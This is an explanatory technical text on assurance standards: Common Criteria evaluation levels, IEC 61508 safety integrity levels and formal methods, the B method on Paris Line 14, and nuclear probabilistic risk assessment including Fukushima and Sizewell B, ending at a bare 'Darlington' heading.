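The worldwide recognition agreement has given developers little reason to aim for the highest levels. Countries at first accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 they have generally accepted them only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 for product types with a jointly written set of requirements, so a proof at EAL7 earns no extra recognition under this agreement. European countries made a separate agreement that recognised certificates for smart cards and similar devices up to EAL7. The Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024),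 which is guidance from European certifiers, reports that smart-card chips and Java Card platforms account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates of the past 20 years. The European agreement probably helps to explain this concentration.

Cards also suit the method because they are small and a manufacturer can spread the cost of a proof over millions of copies. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria limits the practical use of EAL7 to products with "tightly focused security functionality". It says EAL4 is probably the highest level that a developer can economically add to an existing product line.

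In 2019, France certified ProvenCore at EAL7, a level few software products have reached. ProvenCore is a small operating-system kernel from the French company Prove & Run that mainly keeps programs isolated from each other. The company designed it for proof from the beginning. A device can run ProvenCore beside a large system such as Linux, so that sensitive functions depend on the small proved kernel and the large system needs no proof. ProvenCore shows that useful software can reach EAL7 if the security problem can be confined to a small part of the device.

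### A stricter rule and an exemption

Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria let developers choose which policies to model. The French agency DCSSI noticed that the criteria did not let evaluators criticise a choice that was too narrow, so France kept its own check. The 2022 edition removed the choice by requiring a formal model of all the product's security functions at both EAL6 and EAL7.

European certifiers found that this could be too much work for complex products. The Joint Interpretation Library therefore let developers continue to model only parts of a product, but set a minimum scope. For a chip, the model must cover memory management and code loading where the chip has them. For a Java Card platform, it must cover the firewall between apps. The certificate must state the level of the whole product and identify the parts that have a formal model.

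The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, but the European Union has kept it in its certification scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. *Formal methods* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, permits the same partial modelling, and the EU adopted it with an amendment to the scheme in December 2025. The levels are also under revision, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a new edition of the part of the standard that defines them.

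The EUCC has two legal levels of its own, "substantial" and "high". They depend on the strength of the attacker that the evaluators consider, not on formal proof. An EAL4+ chip with the strongest vulnerability analysis and no formal proof can receive the same "high" rating as an EAL7 product.

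## How IEC 61508 combines failure rates with recommended methods

IEC 61508 uses one label, the safety integrity level (SIL), for both a probability target and a set of development methods. A SIL 3 rating for a gas-shutdown system means engineers have calculated how often its hardware will fail, and developers have written its software by methods rigorous enough for that level. The calculated probability mainly describes random hardware failures, so the SIL is not a single measurement of the whole system.

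The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first version of IEC 61508 in 1998. Before the 1980s, industrial plants built their shutdown logic from relays. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety* that many safety engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that followed, because software faults could stay hidden for long periods. Companies worked together on the standard to find a safe way to use the controllers. Railways, process plants and carmakers now have their own versions.

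### The four levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, such as closing the gas valve when the pressure exceeds 70 bar. IEC 61508 has one scale for functions that have to act less than once a year on average, and another for functions that act more often or run continuously.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
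|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a thousand allows about 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour. The strictest value in the right-hand column, 10⁻⁹, equals the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

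A risk analysis determines which level a function needs. Suppose the gas pressure would burst the pipe once every ten years without the shutdown function, and the operator will accept one burst in 2,000 years. The function has to make bursts 200 times rarer, so it may fail on no more than 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. That limit covers the sensor, the controller and the valve together. A valve that fails on 1.2% of demands, as the British offshore valves did, exceeds the limit on its own. The operator would have to add a second valve, use a more reliable one, or test the valve more often to find failures sooner.

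Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate anything that reliable. Railway signalling engineers use it regularly because they have few other systems that could reduce the risk.

### A calculation and a grade

For hardware, engineers calculate the failure probability from the failure rates of the parts, much as they do in aviation. Because the result may be too optimistic, IEC 61508 also sets a minimum number of spare components, which Lundteigen compares to "brake pads" on the calculations. The minimum depends on how well engineers understand the component and on what share of its failures are either safe or detected. In her example, a complex pressure sensor for which that share is 85% can serve alone in a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 2 function needs two of them, even if one would meet the numerical target.

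A manufacturer can use a simpler rule if it has extensive field records. The certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours in at least ten different applications. With 1,000 units in use, that would take about 3.4 years, and a product upgrade could invalidate the records.

For systematic failures, IEC uses a grade called systematic capability, which has no failure probability attached. In a specification on mathematical techniques for software, IEC (2024) defines it as a measure of confidence, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4, that a component meets the systematic requirements of a given SIL. A SIL 3 function, for example, requires components graded at least SC 3. Developers can generally claim a higher grade by using more of the recommended techniques.

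The two tracks can therefore produce a misleading total. Suppose the hardware of a SIL 3 function fails on five demands in 10,000, and its software is graded SC 3. If an undiscovered software mistake made the function fail on another 1% of demands, it would perform at SIL 1, and the hardware calculation would not reveal this. Lundteigen explains that restrictions on working methods are supposed to keep such failures negligible. Field data also include some systematic failures, as Goff's valve records did, so the two tracks are less separate in practice than in theory.

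### Two channels with a shared cause

Engineers often use two channels for the higher levels, so that either one can shut down the plant. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on one demand in a million, a better result than SIL 4 requires. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both:

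```
independent channels:   10⁻³ × 10⁻³                   =  1.0 × 10⁻⁶

shared causes:          0.05 × 10⁻³                   =  5.0 × 10⁻⁵
separate causes:        (0.95 × 10⁻³) × (0.95 × 10⁻³) =  0.09 × 10⁻⁵
total:                                                   5.1 × 10⁻⁵
```

The second channel improves reliability about twentyfold instead of a thousandfold. Shared causes account for 98% of the remaining failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would cut the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers can try to reduce it by physically separating the channels or using different equipment, but they usually judge the 5% figure rather than measure it. IEC provides a checklist for estimating it that awards points for features such as separation and diversity.

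Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011) summarises Littlewood and Rushby's proposal for including proof in this kind of calculation. The proposal considers a system with two channels. Channel A is complex, and the assessor uses testing to estimate how often it fails. Channel B only has to bring the system to a safe state, and is simple enough that it might contain no faults. For channel B, the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect instead of how often it fails.

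This avoids a difficulty with ordinary backups, which may fail on the same hard inputs. Channel B is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, so its perfection does not depend on the input. If the assessor pessimistically assumes that an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does, the probability of a system failure is at most the product of the two probabilities. The assessor may still have misunderstood something that affects both estimates, such as a requirement. A further term, C, covers causes of this kind:

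```
C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³  =  about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵
```

Ladkin takes the value of C from a limit used in the British nuclear industry. He describes it as a limit per operating hour but uses it per demand, so the result illustrates the formula and should not count as an estimate for a real system. The value for channel B is more doubtful. An assessor would have to be 99.9% sure that the channel is perfect, despite possible errors in the specification and the proof tool. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past successes, a development method would need to have produced about 1,000 perfect products to justify that confidence on its own. If the assessor were only 95% sure, the total would rise to about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

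### What "highly recommended" means

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists the methods for software. Its tables recommend formal methods at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommend them at SIL 4, both for writing the safety requirements and for designing the software. They rate formal proof the same way for verification. The lecture slide *Safety Standards’ Recomendations* also attributes the SIL 4 recommendation to IEC 1508, the standard's number before publication.

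Neither grade of recommendation makes a proof compulsory. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to explain why. According to Lundteigen, a developer can replace a recommended method with one of similar capability without justifying the choice. In the table for hardware design, formal methods are graded only "recommended", even at SIL 4. The developer must choose at least one of six options, which include formal methods, checklists and inspections.

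The assessor has to decide whether a substitute is good enough. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), a guide for assessors, accepts alternative techniques that "meet the spirit" of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate for the level. The guide also reproduces IEC's informal scale of rigour:

| Rigour | What supports the claim | Example | Minimum suggested for |
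|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Judgment, with few or no objective criteria | Field trials | SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Tests with measured coverage | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | Formal proof | SIL 4, or the highest rigour available |

On this scale, a proof is better evidence than a test with good coverage. DO-333 does not rank one above the other once both satisfy an objective. But the scale is only advice, and the 61508 Association's guide does not fully cover SIL 4, the level where proof matters most.

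### The trouble with ticking a box

Ladkin's main complaint is that IEC 61508 recommends "formal methods" without defining the term precisely enough. Part 3 uses it for mathematical techniques for specifying, designing or checking software, and he counts hundreds of them. He imagines a company that has a summer intern use a theorem prover to prove that a software design meets its requirements. The company could claim to have used formal methods even if the requirements were inadequate or the engineers changed the design after the proof.

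In *The Use of Formal Methods*, a later version of the argument, Ladkin lists 26 tasks for which mature methods exist, such as proving that source code fulfils the design or calculating a program's maximum running time. He developed the list with a group that included Bloomfield, Littlewood and Strigini. An assessor could ask about each task separately. Ladkin also wants developers to demonstrate every step from requirements to compiled code, and to show that run-time errors, such as division by zero, cannot contribute to a dangerous failure.

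*Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) found that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 did not require basic checks that the safety requirements were consistent and complete. It called for new clauses and a technical specification on using formal methods for these checks.

IEC published such a specification in 2024. Developers who follow it must write an unambiguous formal safety specification for the software and justify which of the other clauses apply. They can then choose "assurance points", each consisting of two documents or programs and a property that a proof can establish between them. For the valve program, one assurance point might pair the specification with the source code, and another the source code with the compiled program. In both, the property would be that the second item preserves what the first requires.

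These additions address much of Ladkin's complaint, because a developer now has to state what a proof connects. IEC also acknowledges that the methods recommended in Part 3 do not rule out failures during execution. But a company can still follow the main standard without using the 2024 specification.

The broader dispute is whether a list of methods can justify a SIL for software at all. Ladkin points out that IEC bases its approach on acceptable failure rates but sets none for software, because engineers usually cannot estimate them. He reports that some critics consider this incoherent. He also finds no reliable demonstration that particular working methods make products better, since the quality of the work matters too.

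Even so, Ladkin defended part of the scheme in a 2020 mailing-list message, calling the general idea "sort of right". He would trust software written thoroughly in SPARK and compiled with verified tools more than code from an unknown supplier whose work nobody had checked. Olwen's reply was more critical, complaining of companies that tick boxes without asking whether a practice suits its purpose.

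Lundteigen defends SILs on the practical ground that they can set different requirements for programming languages, review procedures and design tools, whereas a failure probability does not tell engineers which of these to use. This is a good reason to have levels, but it does not justify treating SIL 3 software as though someone had measured its failure rate. IEC 61508 would avoid some of that confusion if it did not use the same four numbers for both failure-rate targets and recommended methods.

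### Operating history as evidence

IEC does offer one way to connect software with a failure probability. Annex D of Part 7 describes how a developer can use a record of failure-free operation to qualify existing software for a SIL. The annex is guidance, not a requirement. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures:

| SIL | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence |
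|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

(Daniels and Tudor print 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This must be a slip, because 95% confidence already takes 3 million hours.)

The figures come from applying the zero-failure formula for software testing to the strictest value in each band. Showing that the software is just inside the band would take a tenth as much evidence. Ladkin uses this easier condition for SIL 1 and still arrives at nearly 500,000 hours, or about 57 years for a single copy.

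Running many copies can accumulate those hours faster, but all of them must run the same version, and a supplier that issues regular updates might never collect enough hours on any one version. The software must also have been used in the same way as it will be in the new application, and someone must have detected every failure.

Ladkin considers these conditions so strict that the annex is almost useless for most software. He also rejects accepting slightly different conditions in return for slightly less confidence. Software has many branch points, so a small change in its inputs can cause a completely different response. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

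Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption of a constant failure probability for most programs, but they allow that it might hold for a simple interlock with no memory. The valve program nearly fits that description, but it stores whether it has tripped. Daniels and Tudor are also concerned about commercial pressure to accept ordinary off-the-shelf software in critical systems based on its service history.

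The table still shows how large a convincing record has to be. For rarely needed SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions, a few thousand realistic tests may be feasible. At SIL 4, IEC highly recommends statistical testing for software validation, although Annex D would require at least 300,000 demands without a failure.

### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

French railway engineers went further than the standard requires. In October 1998, the Paris transport operator RATP opened the driverless Line 14. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical part of the line's control software using the B method, created by the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial.

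In the B method, an engineer describes the system's state, the operations that change it, and an invariant that must always hold. For a train following another, a much simplified version might be:

```
invariant:   permitted limit ≤ rear of train ahead − safety margin
operation:   move the permitted limit to x
condition:   x ≤ rear of train ahead − safety margin
```

The engineer proves that every operation preserves the invariant. The engineer then replaces this description with a more detailed one, perhaps including a loop that searches the track section by section, and proves that the new version still satisfies the original. After several such steps, the description is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into ordinary code. The method therefore connects the specification to the source code, which the proofs required by the Common Criteria do not have to do.

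According to figures Abrial published in 2006, the project produced about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. The developers had to prove 27,800 statements. Software proved about 92% of them automatically, and people completed the rest, around 2,250, in roughly seven person-months. Matra dropped unit tests for this software but still tested the complete system. For a driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, developers later proved about 43,600 statements, of which about 3% needed human help.

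In 2007, engineers at ClearSy, which sells tools for the B method, wrote that the safety-critical software on Line 14 was still version 1.0 and that nobody had found a bug in it since the proofs. That is a remarkable record for software of this size, but ClearSy has an interest in the method, and the record does not show how a conventionally developed system would have performed on the same line.

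The proofs did not have to cover the hardware, because the software ran on a special processor that attached check codes to its data to detect hardware errors and many compilation mistakes. Engineers could estimate how often an error would escape those codes. The project therefore had a sound technical basis for combining proof of the logic with a probability for random faults.

The application also suited proof unusually well. A train can normally stop safely when its control system detects a problem, and the central safety rules are exact statements about positions and speeds. RATP had already used formal methods in an earlier system on a suburban line, and it expected to operate the new software for many years. It could justify paying for specialist expertise, while a buyer of one small controller could not.

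### Britain's mandate for formal methods

The British Ministry of Defence tried to require proof across a much wider range of products. Its interim Defence Standard 00-55, issued in 1991, made formal specification and verification compulsory for safety-critical software. The 1997 revision allowed more freedom to adapt the requirements for less critical systems.

At least one project suggested that the policy could work. The company Praxis developed a system to advise a ship's crew whether a helicopter could operate safely in the current conditions. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that proofs about the specification took 2.5% of the project's effort and found 16% of the faults, while unit testing took 25% and found about the same share. Part of this advantage came from doing the proofs before the tests, when more of the early mistakes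 were left to find. Several of the people reporting the results had also worked on the project. The comparison is still strong evidence that proof can be affordable for an experienced team working on a suitable system.

The ministry dropped the mandate in December 2004, when it replaced 00-55 with a new issue of Defence Standard 00-56 that required a safety case but left the choice of methods to the contractor. A new standard numbered 00-55 appeared in the following decade, but it allows contractors to build on recognised civil standards and does not restore the general requirement for proof.

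The ministry bought everything from small controllers to complete aircraft, often from foreign suppliers or as existing products. Suppliers could not easily add a formal development history to software they had already written, and few companies had the necessary skills. Compulsory methods also gave contractors an awkward defence if something went wrong, because they could say they had done what the customer prescribed. With a safety case, the contractor remains responsible for the argument that the system is safe. But a weak assessor may accept a persuasive argument where 00-55 would have required a proof.

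The different outcomes had more to do with the scope of the requirement than with the quality of formal methods. RATP and Matra applied proof to one well-understood function and kept the necessary experts involved, whereas the ministry asked a whole industry to adopt it.

### The third edition

IEC is close to replacing the 2010 edition. A committee draft went to national committees in 2022. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, expected some changes to make people "very unhappy". On 1 June 2026, IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval. The third edition was still unpublished in early October, and voting on several other parts is scheduled to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

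The revision deals with several of the disputed points. In Part 1, IEC has clarified the difference between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability a component has achieved. Part 2 has new requirements on common-cause failures, and Part 7 has new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D.

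## Core-damage frequency in nuclear regulation

Aviation regulators limit each catastrophic failure condition separately. Nuclear regulators also want one estimate for the whole plant, so engineers add up the estimated frequencies of all the accident sequences they can identify. The usual total is the core-damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a working value of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one accident in 10,000 years of running one reactor. The NRC treats the estimate as one piece of evidence, and a low estimate does not excuse an operator from the engineering rules.

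### From health risks to reactor accidents

The safety goals the NRC set in 1986 rest on two numerical objectives for people living near a plant (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, 2016). Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

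Each year, accidents killed about five in 10,000 Americans and cancer about two in 1,000, so the objectives work out as follows:

```
prompt death:   0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴  =  5 × 10⁻⁷ per year
fatal cancer:   0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³  =  2 × 10⁻⁶ per year
```

To check a plant against these limits directly, analysts would have to model everything from the first broken pipe to the wind direction, the evacuation and the eventual cancers. The NRC therefore adopted two substitutes that are easier to calculate. In 1990 it accepted a CDF of 10⁻⁴ as a substitute for the cancer objective. Later in the decade it added a large early release frequency (LERF) of 10⁻⁵ as a substitute for the limit on prompt deaths. A large early release escapes rapidly, before emergency measures such as evacuation can protect people nearby.

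In 2007 an NRC study checked the substitutes using pessimistic assumptions. It took the chance that a large early release would promptly kill a nearby resident as about 3%, and the chance of a fatal cancer after core damage with an open containment building as about 0.4%:

```
large early release:   10⁻⁵ × 0.03   =  3 × 10⁻⁷   (limit 5 × 10⁻⁷)
core damage:           10⁻⁴ × 0.004  =  4 × 10⁻⁷   (limit 2 × 10⁻⁶)
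```

Both results are below the limits, so a plant that meets the working values should also meet the health objectives. But neither objective covers lost homes or contaminated land, which are much of what makes a reactor accident a disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths from radiation, yet more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The release measure is also vague. The American definition of a large early release gives no quantity, whereas Finland and Canada define a large release as 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a radioactive fission product. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only large early release so far, although its radiation caused no prompt deaths outside the plant.

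### A small risk assessment

Engineers estimate CDF with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines initiating events and component failures to estimate accident frequencies. A PRA describes what can go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants.

An initiating event is anything that disturbs normal operation, such as a pipe break, a fire or an earthquake. Suppose the power lines to a plant fail once every 20 years on average. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, and the cooling pumps need electricity. The plant has two diesel generators to power them. It also has a pump driven by steam from the reactor, which can cool the core until the batteries that run the pump's controls are empty.

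The engineers draw an event tree, which branches at each point where a protection works or fails. The probability at a branch often comes from a fault tree like those used in aviation. Here, each generator has a 2% chance of failing to start or run, and one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both. The probability that both generators fail is 0.00136, calculated the same way as for two safety channels under IEC 61508.

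The engineers then follow the branches. They assume that the steam pump fails 5% of the time and that, if it works, there is a 10% chance that power does not return before the batteries run out:

| Sequence after the power lines fail (0.05 per year) | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.99864 | 0.0499 | Safe |
| Both generators and the steam pump fail | 0.05 × 0.00136 × 0.05 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
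| Both generators fail, the pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.00136 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
| Both generators fail, the pump works, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.00136 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Safe |

The frequencies of the two damaging sequences add up to about 10⁻⁵ per year. A real PRA has thousands of sequences, but their frequencies are added in the same way. If other internal faults contribute 10⁻⁵, fires 2 × 10⁻⁵ and earthquakes 10⁻⁵, the plant's CDF is 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the working value. If 6% of core-damage accidents lead to a large early release, the LERF is 3 × 10⁻⁶.

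The list of accident sequences can be more useful than the total core-damage frequency. The 1975 study showed that a small pipe break could matter more than the large break that plants were designed to survive, and that human error and common-cause failures deserved more attention. PRAs later found that a complete loss of electrical power was a serious risk, so in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand one for a specified time.

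### How uncertain the total is

Failure probabilities, such as 2% for a generator, are estimates. Analysts therefore give each one a range of possible values, with a probability for each value, and recalculate the model many times using values drawn from those ranges. The results form a distribution for the CDF.

Siu and colleagues give an example in which the analyst is 90% sure that the CDF lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ because the small chance of a very high CDF raises it. The NRC makes some allowance for uncertainty by comparing the mean with its working values.

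Squaring the average failure rate of two identical generators understates the chance that both fail, because if one is worse than expected, the other probably is too. Suppose analysts think the generators' shared failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Leaving shared causes of failure aside, squaring the 2% average gives 0.0004 for a double failure. The correct answer is the average of 0.0001 and 0.0009, or 0.0005, which is 25% higher. This correction is separate from the one for common-cause failure, since it comes from what the analysts don't know about the generators.

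In the older studies that reported a range, the upper end was usually at least about ten times the lower end. Those ranges mostly reflect uncertainty in the input values. They typically leave out uncertainty about whether the model is right, and they cannot include accidents that nobody thought to model.

### What Regulatory Guide 1.174 does with the number

Operators often want to change something the NRC has already approved, such as how long a generator may be out of service for repairs. They can support the request with a PRA by following Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide sorts requests by how much they would increase risk per reactor-year:

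| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without a full calculation of the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is much too high |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

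Suppose the operator in the example wants to take each generator out of service for an additional 1% of the year, or about three and a half days. During those days the plant depends on the other generator, which fails 2% of the time:

```
extra chance that neither is available:  2 × 0.01 × 0.02         =  4 × 10⁻⁴
core damage if neither is available:     0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1)     =  0.145
increase in CDF:                         0.05 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.145  =  2.9 × 10⁻⁶
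```

The increase is in the middle band. The plant's total CDF, about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the LERF figures meet the conditions for that band, so the NRC would consider the request. If the operator asked for one extra day per generator, the increase would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the request would fall in the easiest band.

Passing this comparison satisfies only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, include a plan to monitor its effects and, unless the operator is asking for an exemption, comply with existing regulations.

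The NRC looks at four layers of defence in depth: a robust design, systems that prevent core damage, a containment building that holds in radioactive material, and measures such as evacuation that protect the public. The operator has to show that the change does not badly weaken any of these layers or make the plant depend too heavily on procedures. For example, if staff would have to connect a portable generator by hand whenever a permanent one was out of service, the operator would have to justify relying on them to do so. The operator would also have to check separately for new common causes of failure, even though the PRA already includes some.

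Safety margins are the difference between what equipment is expected to withstand and what it can withstand. The operator normally shows they are sufficient by meeting the approved engineering codes and the limits in the plant's existing safety analysis. After the change, it has to keep checking that the equipment performs as the calculation assumed. If the generators began failing 4% of the time, the 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ figure would no longer justify the extra repair time.

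Operators can combine several changes in one request, but the NRC limits how they may offset risks. They should not offset an increase in risk from a fairly common event, such as a leaking steam-generator tube, with a reduction in risk from rare earthquakes. Even if the two calculated changes are equal, the estimate for earthquakes is probably much less reliable.

The boundaries between the bands are deliberately blurry. An operator whose result is slightly above a boundary can argue that the model was pessimistic or that the change has benefits the PRA missed, and a request slightly below one gets closer scrutiny. This leaves room for special pleading, but a sharp boundary would also encourage operators to adjust their assumptions until their results fell just below it. Under the guide, operators cannot use this flexibility for changes they may approve themselves, and must submit such a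 change to the NRC if its result exceeds a limit.

In theory, the NRC could let operators drop any protection whose cost exceeded its calculated benefit, as long as the plant remained adequately safe. It chose a stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. PRAs have still helped operators get requirements removed. For example, the NRC relaxed its rules on controlling combustible gas in some containment buildings after PRAs showed that the existing measures would not work in the accidents that mattered most.

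### Do the estimates match history?

Nuclear power has had enough serious accidents to allow a rough comparison. After Fukushima, several researchers divided the number of past accidents by the total years of reactor operation. Siu and colleagues collected their results and made a similar calculation for the United States:

| Reactors and accidents counted | Reactor-years | CDF per reactor-year |
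|---|---|---|
| Worldwide: 11 accidents, including several at early reactors | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Worldwide: 6 accidents (Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima) | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| United States, light-water reactors: 1 accident (Three Mile Island) | 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| PRAs for 61 American reactors | Not applicable | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, average 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The result depends on which events count as accidents and whether Fukushima counts as one or three. A narrower count of three accidents, with Fukushima as one of them, gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, still four times the average American PRA estimate.

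Critics concluded that PRAs understate the risk. 15,400 reactor-years would produce 0.77 accidents on average if all the world's reactors had a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The six accidents in the table happened on four separate occasions, and at that CDF the chance of four or more such occasions would be less than 1%.

The NRC replies that this calculation treats very different reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl had a Soviet design unlike any American power reactor, and Fermi 1 was an early experimental plant. Operators have also changed their plants since Three Mile Island in 1979, partly because PRAs exposed weaknesses. Estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, so a worldwide average is a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant.

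The American record by itself is compatible with the American estimates. At a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 3,840 reactor-years would produce at least one accident about 17% of the time, so a single accident is at most mildly surprising. The 90% range for the CDF based on that record is 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is too wide to settle the dispute.

The NRC's argument is strongest for the decisions the agency makes, because a PRA can show whether a particular plant needs another generator, which a worldwide average cannot. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the absolute values. In the mid-1990s, PRAs implied an average American CDF of about 10⁻⁴, twice the later figure. Some of the reduction came from improvements to the plants, but some came from changes in the models, which did not reduce the actual risk.

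Siu and colleagues also had a side in this dispute, since an NRC commissioner had started their project to answer the critics. But they concede that analysts should re-examine their methods if PRA estimates differ greatly from the historical record. When the NRC checked individual components, the failure rates used in PRAs generally agreed with operating records. So if the total core-damage frequencies are too low, the likelier causes are accidents and connections between failures that the PRAs left out.

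Estimates for new reactor designs are lower still, from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A hundred reactors at the bottom of that range would average one core-damage accident every 250,000 years. Operating experience cannot confirm such a figure, just as testing cannot confirm 10⁻⁹ for aircraft software.

### The wave that was not in the model

In March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the generators. A few air-cooled ones survived, but those at two of the reactors were useless because the water had also flooded the electrical panels that distributed their power. Three reactor cores melted.

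A PRA that leaves out such a wave can greatly underestimate the risk, as the worked example shows. The example multiplies the probabilities of losing the power lines and losing both generators, as if these were mostly independent events, but an earthquake and its tsunami can cause both. If a large enough wave arrives once in 1,000 years and disables all cooling, it contributes 10⁻³ per year to the core-damage frequency. That is a hundred times the example's total for power failures, and more accurate data on generator failures would not correct the omission.

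Japanese operators' PRAs had concentrated on faults that began inside the plant, although there was evidence that a large tsunami was possible. Geologists had found sand left far inland by a tsunami in 869, and a 2008 calculation for TEPCO gave a possible tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for further study and did not strengthen its defences in time.

Analysts call this problem completeness uncertainty. The NRC says it is difficult, if not impossible, to determine how much risk comes from something nobody has analysed. It also acknowledges that current methods cannot directly calculate how an organisation's behaviour affects risk. A better PRA might therefore have included the tsunami, but probably not the chance that managers would put off acting on the warning.

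In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators that could cool the reactors if an extreme event disabled the permanent equipment. This protection does not depend on an accurate estimate of how often such events occur.

### Sizewell B

Reactor protection systems detect dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down. When they run on software, the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) must include a probability that the software will fail. British regulators accepted such a figure for Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that began operating in 1995.

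Sizewell B's primary protection system has four channels, and any two can shut the reactor down. All four run the same software, about 100,000 lines of code, so one mistake in it could disable them all. Nuclear Electric, the operator, first claimed that the system would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The regulator wanted two separate arguments for the software, one based on the quality of its development and the other on independent checks.

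For the independent checks, consultants used MALPAS, a tool that works out mathematically what each piece of code does, and compared the results with the specification. Engineers also compared the compiled program in the memory chips with the source code, in case the compiler had introduced errors. Testers fed the system many simulated accidents and checked its responses.

The regulator eventually accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times weaker than the original. The weaker claim needed a tenth as many failure-free tests. The program analysis increased confidence in the software, but there was no agreed way to convert it into a failure probability.

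The weaker claim was enough because, for the more frequent faults, the plant also has a secondary protection system built from magnetic components, with no software. Suppose a fault requires a shutdown once in ten years, the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the secondary system fails on one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the reactor fails to shut down about once in 100 million years. Nuclear Electric had to show that the primary system fails independently of a very different kind of equipment, which is much easier than showing that it fails independently of a second program written from the same specification.

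### Darlington

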